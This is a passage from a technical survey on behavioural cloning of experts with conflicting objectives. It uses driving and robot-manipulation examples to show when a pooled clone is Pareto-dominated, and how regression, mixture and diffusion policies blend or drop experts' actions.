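The driver who slows only for the school can also be pooled safely with the cautious expert, since both are optimal if a unit of risk is worth 10 minutes. But adding her to a pool of the other two does not make that pool safe. With equal shares, the clone of all three saves 7 minutes for 4 units of risk, which is better than before but still worse on both counts than her own 10 minutes for 1 unit.

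Geometrically, experts share weights when all their return vectors lie on one face of the polytope that belongs to the Pareto front. Li and colleagues give a test for such faces. A face lies on the front if and only if a strictly positive vector can be formed by adding non-negative multiples of the outward normals of the facets (the largest flat sides) that meet there. This vector is a shared weight vector for every policy on the face. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, note that the efficient solutions of such a decision process form a union of faces that is connected but generally not convex. One can move from any expert to any other along the front, but the route usually bends. Averaging follows the straight line between the experts instead, which leaves the front when they don't share a face on it.

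With three or more objectives, checking the experts in pairs is not enough. Suppose there is one state, and three experts always take different actions, worth (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A fourth, unused action is worth (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). For any two experts, some weighting of the objectives makes both optimal. For example, under weights (1, 1, 0.1) the first two experts score 1 and the fourth action scores only 0.84. But the three experts score the same only if the weights are equal, and then the fourth action scores 1.2 to their 1, so no weighting makes all three optimal. Any pair can therefore be pooled safely, but pooling all three produces a clone that earns 1/3 on each objective and is dominated by the fourth action, which earns 0.4.

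### A loss that more data cannot remove

A result of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues puts a number on the failure. Their Theorem 2.2 states that there is a problem in which another policy beats the pooled clone by at least 1/(3(1−γ)) on every objective. The proof constructs one with a single state, two objectives and three actions:

- a₁ earns (1, 0) at every step,
- a₂ earns (0, 1),
- a₃ earns (5/6, 5/6).

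One expert always takes a₁ and the other always takes a₂. Both are Pareto-optimal, because neither of the other actions matches a₁ on the first objective or a₂ on the second. Each expert contributes half of the samples, so the clone takes a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/2 each. It earns 1/2 per step on each objective, and its return vector is

( 0.5/(1−γ), 0.5/(1−γ) ).

A policy that always takes a₃ earns 5/6 per step on both objectives, so its return on each is (5/6)/(1−γ). That is 1/(3(1−γ)) more than the clone's. With γ = 0.99, the clone's return on each objective is 50, and the better policy's is about 83.3.

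The size of the dataset doesn't affect this calculation. Neither expert ever varies her action, so one sample from each produces the same clone as a billion from each. Imitation errors usually shrink as the data grow, but here the clone copies the pooled data perfectly from the start.

Neither expert ever takes a₃, just as neither commuter takes the ring road, so this example is closer to the commuters' than to the motorway and school street. A learner restricted to recorded actions could not find the better policy here even if it knew the rewards. On the motorway and school street, it could do so by copying the right expert in each place.

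### What sets the size of the gap

The one-third figure depends on the rewards chosen for a₃. In the proof, a₃ earns 0.5 + α on both objectives, and any α between 0 and 0.5 produces a loss of α/(1−γ). At α = 0.5, a₃ would earn (1, 1) and dominate the experts, who would then no longer be Pareto-optimal.

For other problems, Lin and colleagues describe a linear program that finds the largest amount by which some policy can improve on a given one in all objectives at once. They also prove that this gap equals the policy's smallest shortfall under any one weight vector, where the shortfall is the difference between its score and the best possible score, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The clone's score is the average of its experts' scores, so for a pooled clone the result becomes

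gap = min over w of Σⱼ αⱼ [ max_π w·J(π) − w·J(πⱼ) ].

The program finds the weight vector that comes closest to making all the experts optimal, and the gap is their remaining average shortfall from the optimum. For the two drivers, let a minute and a unit of risk each have a weight of one half. Driving fast only on the motorway then scores (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, while both experts score zero, since the hurried one's 11 minutes and 11 units of risk cancel out. Their average shortfall is 4.5, and no other weights make it smaller. This matches the 4.5 minutes and 4.5 units of risk that the clone wastes. The gap depends on the units of measurement, because the program compares a gain of one minute with a gain of one unit of risk.

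A policy with a gap of zero can still be Pareto-dominated. In the version of the driving problem with a third objective that every policy meets in full, no policy can improve on the clone in all three objectives, so the gap is zero even though the clone is dominated. Lin and colleagues detect such cases with a second linear program, which maximises the total gain over all objectives without letting any get worse. Both programs require the rewards and the transition probabilities, which a cloning dataset does not contain.

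The experts' shares of the data limit the gap. In the driving example, the gap is 9p when the hurried expert's share p is at most one half and 9(1−p) when it is larger, so it shrinks to zero as either expert's share approaches one. A similar limit holds in general if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each expert is Pareto-optimal, so if a policy improves on the clone in every objective, an expert with share α still does at least as well as that policy on some objective. On that objective, the clone's return is at least α times the expert's, because the other experts' returns can't be negative. The policy's advantage over the clone there is therefore at most (1−α)/(1−γ). If one expert supplies 90% of the data, the gap cannot exceed a tenth of the largest possible return. For two experts with equal shares, the limit is half the largest possible return, which the construction in Theorem 2.2 approaches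 as α nears 0.5.

The clone loses one third of a point on each objective at every step, so its total discounted loss contains the factor 1/(1−γ). The largest possible return contains the same factor, so the clone loses a third of that return whether the task is short or long.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how far apart the experts are. Suppose a car in a single state can choose among very many speeds, whose rewards for progress and safety lie along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Experts at the two ends produce a clone at (0.5, 0.5), while the middle of the arc is at about (0.707, 0.707), so the gap is about 0.207 in each objective. If the experts are only 9 degrees apart, on either side of the middle, the gap is about 0.002. The distance between them is ten times smaller, but the loss is roughly a hundred times smaller. On a smoothly curved front, then, pooling people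 with similar priorities loses very little, even though the clone is still dominated. Near a sharp corner, the loss shrinks more slowly as the experts get closer. In the driving example, pooling experts just either side of the corner at 10 minutes and 1 unit of risk produces a loss roughly proportional to the distance between them.

### How common dominated pools are

Theorem 2.2 proves that a bad pool exists, but it does not estimate how many pools are bad, and the rewards in its proof can be chosen to make the loss large. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues are careful to say only that cloning the full dataset *can* fail.

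The shared-weights condition gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If two deterministic experts take different actions in a state they both visit, they can share weights only if those actions are equally good under the shared weights. Each such disagreement therefore gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights matters. One disagreement fixes that ratio, and a second will almost always require a different one, just as the motorway required a value of 10 minutes and the school one of 0.1. With d objectives, there are d − 1 numbers to choose, so experts who disagree in d or more such states cannot share weights unless some of the equations happen to agree.

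For two objectives, this matches Li and colleagues' theorem that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. So if two deterministic, Pareto-optimal experts disagree in several states that both visit, their pool is dominated in almost every such problem. People who drive or fold shirts with different priorities are likely to disagree in far more than one state.

"Almost every" refers to rewards and probabilities drawn at random from a continuous range, and real tasks have more structure. If a trip included two identical stretches of motorway, both would have the same 10-minute trade-off. A driver who goes fast on both and slows for the school could be pooled safely with one who is slow everywhere, even though they disagree on both stretches. Driving fast on just one stretch gives a return halfway along the segment between the two drivers' returns. Sheebaelhamd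 and colleagues call this an edge-bound policy.

The counting argument also doesn't establish how large the loss is. If the front is smoothly curved and the experts have similar priorities, the clone's loss may be too small to notice. The loss can be large only if the experts' priorities are very different and some compromise policy gives up little of what either expert wants.

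## Which utility functions rule the pooled policy out

So far, a policy's score has been a weighted sum of its returns. Real preferences may be less simple. A commuter, for example, might care a lot about the first five minutes saved and hardly at all about the next five. A utility function can represent such preferences because it can use any rule to turn a return vector into a single number. It is strictly increasing if that number rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues state that a clone of a speed expert and a safety expert optimises no coherent, increasing utility function of the returns. Whether that is right depends on whether the function is applied to a policy's average results over many trips or to the result of each trip.

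### Utility of the averages

Let G be the return vector of a single run, so that J(π) is the average of G. The scalarised expected return, u(J(π)), applies the utility function u to that average. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, consider this appropriate when the same user runs a policy many times and the returns accumulate. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, give the example of a power plant whose emissions may vary from day to day as long as the yearly total stays below a limit.

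Under this criterion a dominated policy is never best, because the policy that dominates it scores higher under any strictly increasing u. For example, a commuter might score each policy by multiplying its average minutes saved by how far its average risk falls below 11 units. Both experts score zero and the pooled clone scores 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25, so this commuter prefers the clone to either expert. But driving fast only on the motorway scores 10 × 10 = 100.

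If u never falls but sometimes stays level, the clone can tie with the policy that dominates it, but it is never the only best policy. For example, someone who asks only that trips save at least 5 minutes on average, for at most 6 units of risk, is equally happy with either policy.

Curved utility functions also add no new candidates for the best policy. A policy that is best for some strictly increasing function of the averages must be Pareto-optimal. By the result of Qiu and colleagues, it is then also best for some strictly positive weights if policies may randomise. So if a pool fails the shared-weights condition, the pooled policy is not best for any of these functions.

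### Utility of each trip

The alternative is to apply u to each run's return and then average, which gives the expected scalarised return, E[u(G)]. Roijers and colleagues recommend it for medical treatment, because a patient goes through an illness once and doesn't benefit from a good average across other patients. Averaging before or after applying u gives the same result if u is a weighted sum, but for other functions the order can reverse how two policies rank.

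Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with two lotteries. The first pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, an average of (3, 3). The second pays (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise, an average of (1.9, 2.9). The first has the better average on both objectives. But if u is the sum of the squares of the two entries, the average utility is 19 for the first lottery and 19.4 for the second, because the rare 10 becomes 100 when squared. So when utility depends on single trips, a policy with dominated averages can still have higher expected utility, and policies have to be compared on the outcomes of individual trips.

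The pooled clone of the hurried and the cautious driver chooses its speed separately on the motorway and past the school, so it produces four kinds of trip:

| Trip | Minutes saved | Units of risk | Pooled clone | One coin toss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in both places | 11 | 11 | 25% | 50% |
| Fast on the motorway only | 10 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Fast past the school only | 1 | 10 | 25% | 0% |
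| Slow in both places | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Neither expert drives slowly on the motorway and then fast past the school. That trip saves 9 fewer minutes than its reverse and carries 9 more units of risk, so every strictly increasing utility function ranks it lower.

This is enough to rule the clone out. Let u(m, k) be the utility of a trip that saves m minutes for k units of risk. The same small shift as before, driving fast with probability 1/2 + ε on the motorway and 1/2 − ε past the school, changes the clone's average utility by

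ε [u(10, 1) − u(1, 10)] + ε² [u(10, 1) + u(1, 10) − u(11, 11) − u(0, 0)].

The first bracket is positive. The second may be negative, but its factor ε² shrinks faster than ε, so a small enough shift always improves the clone. The formula also holds if the experts supply unequal shares of the data. The improved policy is memoryless, like the clone, so the clone is not optimal even among memoryless policies.

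If the second objective counted accidents instead of units of risk, luck would affect the result of each trip. Driving fast only on the motorway would still always save more time and have a lower chance of an accident, so its average utility would still be higher than the reverse trip's.

### One coin toss per trip

Now suppose a coin toss before each trip decides which expert the car will copy all the way to work. The averages are again 5.5 minutes and 5.5 units of risk, but the car never drives fast only past the school.

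Some per-trip utility functions make this coin toss optimal. Suppose a commuter counts each minute saved as +1 and each unit of risk as −1, and adds a bonus of 10 if the trip either saves the full 11 minutes, enough to catch an early train, or involves no risk. A trip in either expert's style scores 10, driving fast only on the motorway scores 9, and driving fast only past the school scores −9. The coin toss scores 10 on every trip, which no policy can beat, while the clone averages 5. If the same function is applied to average minutes saved and average risk instead, driving fast only on the motorway still scores 9, but the coin toss and the clone both score 0. Even with the per-trip function, the commuter doesn't need the coin toss, because either expert alone also scores 10, and the average utility of a coin toss can never exceed that of the better option.

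The clone matches the coin toss in its averages but not in its spread of outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that this can be unavoidable for policies without memory. They construct a three-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which every memoryless policy's distribution of total reward is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.5 from that of an expert with memory. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the clone's distribution of minutes saved differs from the coin toss's by only half a minute, and its distribution of risk by half a unit. The clone differs more in how it combines the two, because it sometimes takes 10 units of risk to save one minute.

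Lazzati and Metelli propose letting the policy's choice depend on the reward collected so far, which requires knowing the reward function. In the driving example, a car that has saved 10 minutes by the time it reaches the school must have been copying the hurried driver. A clone that receives this figure as input will keep driving as she does, so it reproduces the coin toss. It no longer speeds past the school after driving slowly on the motorway, but its averages are unchanged and still dominated.

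*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) calls a lottery ex-post efficient if every outcome it can produce is Pareto-optimal, and ex-ante efficient if no other lottery improves on it as a whole. If we compare trips by minutes and risk, and lotteries by average minutes and risk, the coin toss is ex-post but not ex-ante efficient, and the pooled clone is neither.

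Not every dominated clone does this badly. The clone that chooses once between the main road and the lanes does so at random. A per-trip utility with a large bonus for the very fastest and the very safest trips makes that clone optimal, even though the ring road has better averages. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' statement therefore holds without exception only for utilities that depend on the averages alone.

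When a run contains many separate choices, random variation averages out and the order of averaging matters less. In the single-state problem behind Theorem 2.2, with γ = 0.99, the clone's return on each objective averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, while always taking the third action yields 83.3 on both. The clone does worse on both objectives unless one of its returns reaches 83.3, which happens less than once in a billion billion runs. Every strictly increasing per-run utility therefore rules this clone out too.

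Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a third possibility, applying the utility function at every step and adding up the results. This suits immediate harms, such as collision injuries, which rise steeply with the force of the impact. The clone and the coin toss then always score the same, because the clone takes each action in each state as often as the coin toss does. Neither is optimal in the driving example, because driving fast and driving slowly cannot be equally good both on the motorway and past the school. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three timescales. For example, an employer whose staff handle toxic substances has to limit the dose per day, per month and over the years.

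### If the policy may not randomise

In some settings, people object to making decisions at random. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. A ban on randomising can remove every policy that dominates the pooled policy, as in the previous section. The pooled policy may then be better than every permitted compromise.

An adapted example has one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. No policy that always repeats one action dominates another such policy, and the third action is the only compromise among them. Pooling equal data from an expert who always takes the first action and one who always takes the second gives a clone that earns an average of (1.5, 1.5) per step, more than the compromise on both objectives. But the clone randomises, so allowing only policies that repeat one action would exclude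 the clone as well as any policies that outperform it. Always choosing the clone's most likely action would make it deterministic, but it would then copy whichever expert supplied more data.

A deterministic policy can get the benefit of mixing by following a schedule. With γ = 0.99, alternating between the first two actions earns about (150.8, 149.2) in total, compared with (100, 100) for the compromise. The policy only needs to store its last action.

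Even if randomising were banned, the deterministic policy of driving fast only on the motorway would still dominate the clone of the two drivers.

### Objectives missing from the list

Whether a policy is dominated depends on which objectives one counts. A policy that is dominated on travel time and risk may do better on another objective, such as ride comfort or predictability to other drivers.

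Suppose passengers dislike changes of pace. The state at the school must then include the car's speed on the motorway, so that these changes can be counted. The clone also observes that speed, and because neither expert ever changes pace, it drives each trip entirely fast or entirely slowly. It still averages 5.5 minutes saved and 5.5 units of risk, but with no changes of pace. Driving fast only on the motorway requires one change on every trip, so it no longer dominates the clone.

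No policy dominates the pooled policy once changes of pace count as an objective. If a unit of risk is as bad as one minute of delay and a change of pace is as bad as nine, both experts score zero and no other trip scores higher. Both experts are then optimal under the same weights, so the pooled policy is Pareto-optimal. But it is best only for someone who would rather lose nine minutes than slow down once for a school. A policy can therefore be undominated once an omitted objective is included, yet still not be one that many people would want.

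The more objectives there are, the harder it is for another policy to dominate the clone, because it has to match the clone on every one. Roijers and colleagues report that the number of undominated solutions typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and mention a jet-engine controller with eight. With that many objectives, a clone could perform poorly and still be undominated. Adding an objective can make an undominated clone dominated only if another policy ties with it on all the others.

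### Is a random compromise fair?

Both drivers do better under a policy that drives fast only on the motorway than under the pooled clone. The hurried driver, who wants to save time, saves 10 minutes instead of 5.5. The cautious driver, who wants safety, is exposed to 1 unit of risk instead of 5.5. The pooled clone is therefore hard to defend as a fair settlement, even though it gives each expert her way half the time.

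It also does better by each driver's own weights. Suppose a unit of risk is as bad as 0.05 minutes of delay to the hurried driver and 20 minutes to the cautious one. Their scores, in minutes, are:

| Policy | Hurried driver's score | Cautious driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| Her own policy | 10.45 | 0 |
| Fast on the motorway only | 9.95 | −10 |
| Pooled clone, equal shares | 5.225 | −104.5 |
| The other driver's policy | 0 | −209 |

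Both drivers do worse than if they had their own way, but each would lose far more under the clone. Any policy that dominates the clone improves an expert's score if her weights are all positive, but she may be indifferent if one of them is zero. For example, driving fast on 55% of motorway trips and never past the school saves 5.5 minutes with 0.55 units of risk. This policy dominates the clone because it saves the same time with less risk, but a hurried driver who gives risk no weight gains nothing from it.

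The defence works better if the drivers' wishes are all-or-nothing. Suppose one driver cares only about saving the full 11 minutes and the other only about taking no risk. Driving fast only on the motorway then never satisfies either of them. The pooled clone satisfies each on a quarter of trips and neither on the remaining half. A coin toss before each trip satisfies each driver half the time, so fairness still favours the coin toss over the clone.

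Randomizing between efficient options can be inefficient in group decisions too. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, five people choose among four options. Option a pleases the first, third and fourth person, b the second and fifth, c the first and fifth, and d the second and third. Choosing either c or d is efficient, but a coin toss between them gives everyone except the fourth person an even chance of being pleased, while a coin toss between a and b gives all five that chance. Random serial dictatorship, a common procedure in which people take turns in random order to narrow down the options, can be inefficient in the same way. Echenique and colleagues prove that mixing efficient lotteries always produces an efficient lottery exactly when one can choose a utility scale for each person so that all Pareto-optimal outcomes have the same total utility. This closely resembles the shared-weights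 condition, with people in place of objectives.

Fairness does not require a Pareto-dominated policy. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies voting rules that choose a mixture of outcomes when each voter either likes or dislikes each one. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the voters' utilities, is efficient and gives groups strong guarantees in proportion to their size, although voters can sometimes gain by lying about what they like. If one driver cares only about time and the other only about safety, the corresponding product is minutes saved multiplied by risk avoided, the same score the commuter used. Driving fast only on the motorway scores 100, the highest of any policy, while the pooled clone scores 30.25.

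## Blended actions, limited models and scarce data

So far, we have assumed that the pooled clone takes each recorded action exactly as often as the experts did. A neural network trained on a few hundred demonstrations rarely does this. It may blend two experts' actions into one that neither took, drop one expert's action, or fail at the task because it has too few examples. Any of these errors can move the clone's return vector off the straight line between the experts' return vectors, and some of them improve the clone.

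### Squared error and the mean action

Steering angles, speeds and joint positions are numbers, and the simplest way to clone them is regression. The policy outputs one action f(x) in each state, and training minimises the sum of squared errors over all recorded pairs,

Σ (f(x) − a)².

In each state, this sum is smallest when f(x) is the mean of the actions recorded there. If expert j always takes action aⱼ(x) in state x, the result is

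f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) aⱼ(x),

where wⱼ(x) is the share of the samples in state x that came from expert j. These are the weights of the visit-weighted average, but they now apply to the actions themselves instead of their probabilities. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, note that fitting a single bell curve by maximum likelihood gives the same mean.

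Suppose a tree has fallen in the middle of the road. One driver steers 20 degrees to the left of it and another 20 degrees to the right, equally often. An exact clone picks a side at random and gets past. A regression policy that always steered left would have a squared error of 0 on half of the samples and 40² = 1,600 on the other half, which averages 800. A policy that always drove straight ahead would hit the tree, but it would fit the data better, with a squared error of 20² = 400 on every sample.

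*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) found a milder version of this where side roads branch off a car's route. The regression model swerved towards the side road in 89% of runs through these sections, compared with 44% for models that can represent several separate actions. The test covered only three such sections, with three runs each. The models that swerved less did not need fewer human interventions overall, probably because such sections made up a small part of the drive.

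A policy trained by regression can follow one of the demonstrated behaviors instead of blending them. In *Behavior Transformers* (2022), a regression baseline at a simulated junction turned right in 98% of runs and never turned left, although the demonstrations included both turns. This is probably because a car that drifts slightly to the right soon reaches states in which most of the recorded drivers were turning right.

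### When blending helps

Blending can be an advantage when the action in between is sensible. Suppose one driver always travels at 30 km/h and another at 50 km/h, risk per kilometre grows with the square of speed, and the recordings contain one sample per kilometre from each driver. Regression then produces a policy that drives at 40 km/h.

| Policy | Minutes per kilometre | Risk per kilometre (speed squared) |
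|---|---|---|
| Always 30 km/h | 2.0 | 900 |
| Always 50 km/h | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| Coin toss between 30 and 50 each kilometre | 1.6 | 1,700 |
| Always 40 km/h | 1.5 | 1,600 |

The blend is both quicker and safer than the coin toss, so it dominates the exact clone, which would toss the coin. No other speed or mixture of speeds dominates the blend, even though it is an inexact clone. If the car records one sample per minute instead, the slower driver supplies more samples for the same distance and the mean speed falls to 37.5 km/h. At that speed, the car takes 1.6 minutes per kilometre, the same as the coin toss, at a risk of about 1,406 instead of 1,700.

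The general rule depends on how the returns curve. Let Qᵢ(x, a) be the exact clone's expected return on objective i if it takes action a in state x and then carries on as usual. The exact clone earns the average of Qᵢ over the experts' actions, while a policy that blends in this one state earns Qᵢ at their average action. If the graph of Qᵢ bends downwards between those actions, like the top of a hill, the blend earns at least as much. If it bends upwards, like a valley, the blend earns at most as much. When the experts' actions are close together, the difference is approximately

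Qᵢ(x, ā) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x) Qᵢ(x, aⱼ) ≈ −½ Qᵢ″(x, ā) Var(a),

where ā is the mean action, Qᵢ″ the second derivative with respect to the action, and Var(a) the variance of the experts' actions. In the speed example, the return for risk is −v². Its second derivative is −2 and the variance is 100, so the blend gains 100, as in the table. At the fallen tree, the return for safety has a valley straight ahead.

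If every objective's Qᵢ is concave in the action in every state the blended policy visits, that policy does at least as well as the exact clone on all objectives over the whole run. If one objective's Qᵢ is concave and another's is convex, blending may improve the first and harm the second. The rule also assumes that the policy acts sensibly in every state the blended actions lead to, which may include states neither expert recorded.

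Blending the experts' actions can improve on the exact clone and still produce a dominated policy. Suppose the car can travel at any speed between slow and fast on both the motorway and the school street, and that time saved is proportional to the extra speed while risk is proportional to the square of the extra speed. Blending the hurried and cautious experts equally gives a medium speed in both places. This saves 5.5 minutes for 2.75 units of risk, which is half the risk the exact clone takes to save the same time. The blend is still dominated, because driving fast on the motorway and slowly past the school saves 10 minutes for 1 unit of risk.

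### Models that can represent several actions

A mixture policy outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight, and samples an action from one of them. Near the tree, one curve can be centred on the left and another on the right.

A latent-variable policy chooses an action using the state and a hidden code z. During training, an encoder computes z from the state and the recorded action, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the state and z. When the policy is deployed, there is no recorded action to encode, so it samples z from a distribution called the prior. Different values of z can produce different experts' actions.

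A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. Engineers train it by adding noise to recorded actions and fitting a network to remove it. Flow policies are similar, but their network learns a velocity that carries the noise towards an action. Most of these models output a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, trace the problem to operators with different preferences and propose a faster alternative to diffusion. Their network outputs several proposed action sequences at once, and each training step updates only the proposal closest to the recorded sequence, so the proposals specialise. A second network scores each proposal by predicting how close it will be to the recording, and the robot carries out the one with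 the best score. This avoids blending, but the score measures only how closely a proposal resembles the demonstrations, not how fast or safe it is.

A model that can represent both actions gets the car past the tree, but its policy can still be dominated. A mixture, latent-variable or diffusion model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the recorded proportions of actions in every state, so by the averaging result its returns equal the experts' average returns. If that average is dominated, as it is for the hurried and cautious drivers, fitting the pooled data more accurately brings the clone's returns closer to the dominated average.

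### How many actions a trained model keeps

In practice, these models often lose some of the recorded actions. The valid actions in a state can form well-separated groups, called modes. Datres and colleagues studied what limits the number of modes each type of model keeps.

For a latent-variable policy, the limit is information. To reconstruct K equally common modes without error, the code must carry at least log K nats of information about the action beyond what the state provides (a nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the codes close to the prior so that randomly drawn codes decode to sensible actions. The same penalty discourages codes from carrying information about the action. Datres and colleagues prove that, at the best solution,

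information in the code ≤ C/β,

where C is the training loss of a policy that ignores the code. If β is too large, the code cannot tell the modes apart.

Datres and colleagues tested this on a simulated navigation task with two routes. With β = 0.01, the code carried 0.69 nats, about log 2, and the policy succeeded in 97% of runs. With β = 0.31, the code carried 0.11 nats and success fell to 17%, and from β = 0.62 upwards both were zero. The collapse therefore happened at a much lower β than the bound of 1.25, above which reliable recovery of the routes had been ruled out. With four routes, training collapsed at β = 0.04. Too small a penalty also did some harm, because the prior then missed some useful codes. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a well-known latent-variable policy, has a default β of 10, which they expect to produce policies with a single mode.

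For diffusion and flow policies, the limit is how sharply the output can change with the initial noise. Let L be the largest change in the action per unit of noise, and Δ the smallest distance between two modes. Noise samples that lead to different modes must then be at least Δ/L apart. Since most of the noise falls in a limited region, a smooth map has room for only a few modes with substantial probability. The noise between these regions also has to lead somewhere, and it produces actions that belong to no mode. If N modes each have a probability above τ, the probability B of these in-between actions satisfies

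L · B ≥ (N − 1) (Δ/2) φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a policy should pass the tree on each side at least 40% of the time and take an in-between path at most 1% of the time. L must then be at least 19 times Δ. Smoother models send more cars into the tree, even though they have both routes in their repertoire. In tests with 16 routes, a flow policy reached nearly all of them but succeeded in less than half of its runs.

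A diffusion policy can also drop a mode when its training data are balanced. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten policies on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The block started half a turn away from its target, so pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and every training batch contained each demonstration with its mirror image. On average, a policy still pushed the block in its more frequent direction in 97.6% of runs. Eight of the ten policies always pushed it the same way, and the more frequent direction varied with the random seed.

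An ideal denoiser that Zhang and colleagues calculated directly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally often, so the diffusion method was not at fault. Robot actions have few dimensions, so the two directions overlap once noise is added, and the best prediction in the overlap is close to their average. As the noise decreases, the network has to separate the directions again. The trained networks responded to the relevant differences only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal denoiser, so small asymmetries from training could decide the direction. The proposed remedy pairs each action sequence with a nearby noise sample during training, so that different regions of noise lead to different directions. This raised the response to about 45% of the ideal and produced the rarer direction 6 to 14.6 times as often on three simulated tasks.

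When experts have conflicting objectives, dropping a mode can help or hurt. Suppose a clone copies only one driver's speed on the motorway and only one driver's speed past the school, with each determined independently by chance. It can then match either expert, drive fast only on the motorway, or drive fast only past the school. Only the last policy is dominated, but training doesn't make it less likely than the other three. Restoring both speeds in both places brings back the exact clone, which is always dominated in this example.

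### How often benchmarks need several actions

Blending can only do damage where the data contain distinct alternatives, and standard robot benchmarks seem to contain few. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same architecture for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision, such as inserting a part. Replacing the flow policy's random samples with their mean reduced success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. If those samples had been distinct alternatives, averaging them should have done far more harm.

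Flow also kept an advantage on data from a deterministic policy, which contain only one action for each state. Pan and colleagues attribute flow's success to computing the action in several supervised steps, with some noise during training.

To measure how many alternative actions the data contain, Datres and colleagues sampled 1,000 states from each dataset, found similar states in other demonstrations and counted the clusters among the actions that followed. For the next 10 actions, the average was 1.07 clusters on Push-T, 1.01 on LIBERO (a set of tasks with language instructions) and 1.14 on a simulated kitchen. For the next 30 actions, the kitchen had the highest average, at 1.23.

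Plain regression was competitive on some, but not all, of these benchmarks. It outperformed all the other models on a block-pushing task, completing an average of 1.99 of 2 goals, and succeeded in 93.6% of LIBERO runs, where the other models ranged from 92.3% to 97.1%. But with camera images of the kitchen, it completed only 0.53 of 4 subtasks at the end of training, compared with 2.33 for a flow policy.

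The result was very different on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue on either side of a delicate area. The count for the next 30 actions was 2.27. Regression aimed between the two sides and grasped the delicate area in all 20 trials, while a flow policy succeeded in 19. A latent-variable policy succeeded in 17 even though it always chose the same side, so avoiding the average mattered more than keeping both options.

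Even when the average number of sensible actions per state is close to one, a few important states can have several. In Push-T, a block half a turn from its target can be rotated in either direction, but once it starts turning there is usually only one sensible way to continue. *MARS Policy* (2026) therefore preserves several possible actions at ambiguous decision points and uses regression, which is more efficient, elsewhere.

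Low counts also don't show that pooling is harmless when experts have different priorities. The benchmarks were not designed to include such experts, and conflicting priorities don't always produce separate clusters. A hundred drivers whose preferred speeds are spread evenly between 30 and 50 km/h form a single cluster, but an exact clone of them would be slower and riskier than driving at a steady 40 km/h.

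### The cost of pooling a small dataset

A model that can represent every operator's actions still has to learn them from limited data, and adding operators to a dataset of fixed size leaves fewer examples of each one's way of doing the task. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using demonstrations from robomimic, a public benchmark. In its simulated Square task, a robot arm places a square nut on a rod, and in Can it moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Robomimic labels two of these operators Better (experienced), two Okay and two Worse (inexperienced), and Guo and colleagues used the Better and Worse pairs.

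On Square, the researchers trained policies on eight set sizes from 12 to 100 demonstrations, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% from the Worse pair. They used 24 random seeds for each of the three main mixtures (0, 50 and 100%) and 12 for the other two. On Can, they used six sizes from 10 to 100, the three main mixtures and 12 seeds. Each of the 984 policies was a recurrent network that output a mixture of five bell curves, so it could in principle represent different operators' actions. The researchers ran every policy from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and noted when it first succeeded, so they could score the same runs at any time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, including robomimic's limit of 25.

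The success rates below are for Square policies trained on 100 demonstrations. The last two columns give the number of demonstrations needed to match 40 Better ones, calculated from the results for all set sizes.

| Training set | Success within 25 s | Success within 100 s | Equivalent to 40 Better, 25 s | Equivalent to 40 Better, 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Better | 55% | 57% | 40 | 40 |
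| Half and half | 38% | 47% | 55 | 48 |
| All Worse | 35% | 52% | 62 | 44 |

Much of the Worse pair's disadvantage on Square came from slowness. Their demonstrations took 1.93 times as long on average, and the policies trained on them were also slow, so many of their successes counted only when the time limit was longer. The disadvantage was more persistent on Can, where an all-Worse set had to be 1.88 times as large as an all-Better set to perform as well with a 25-second limit, and still 1.61 times as large with a 100-second limit.

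The half-and-half set did worse than expected from the results for each half. On Square with a 25-second limit, one Better demonstration is worth 1.55 Worse ones, so demonstrations in an equal mixture should be worth an average of (1 + 1/1.55)/2 = 0.82 Better ones each. About 49 mixed demonstrations should then match 40 Better ones, but it took about 55. Averaged over the seeds, the mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted (95% interval 6% to 21%). The excess was between 13% and 14% at every time limit tested. On Can, it was 9% (95% interval 1% to 17%).

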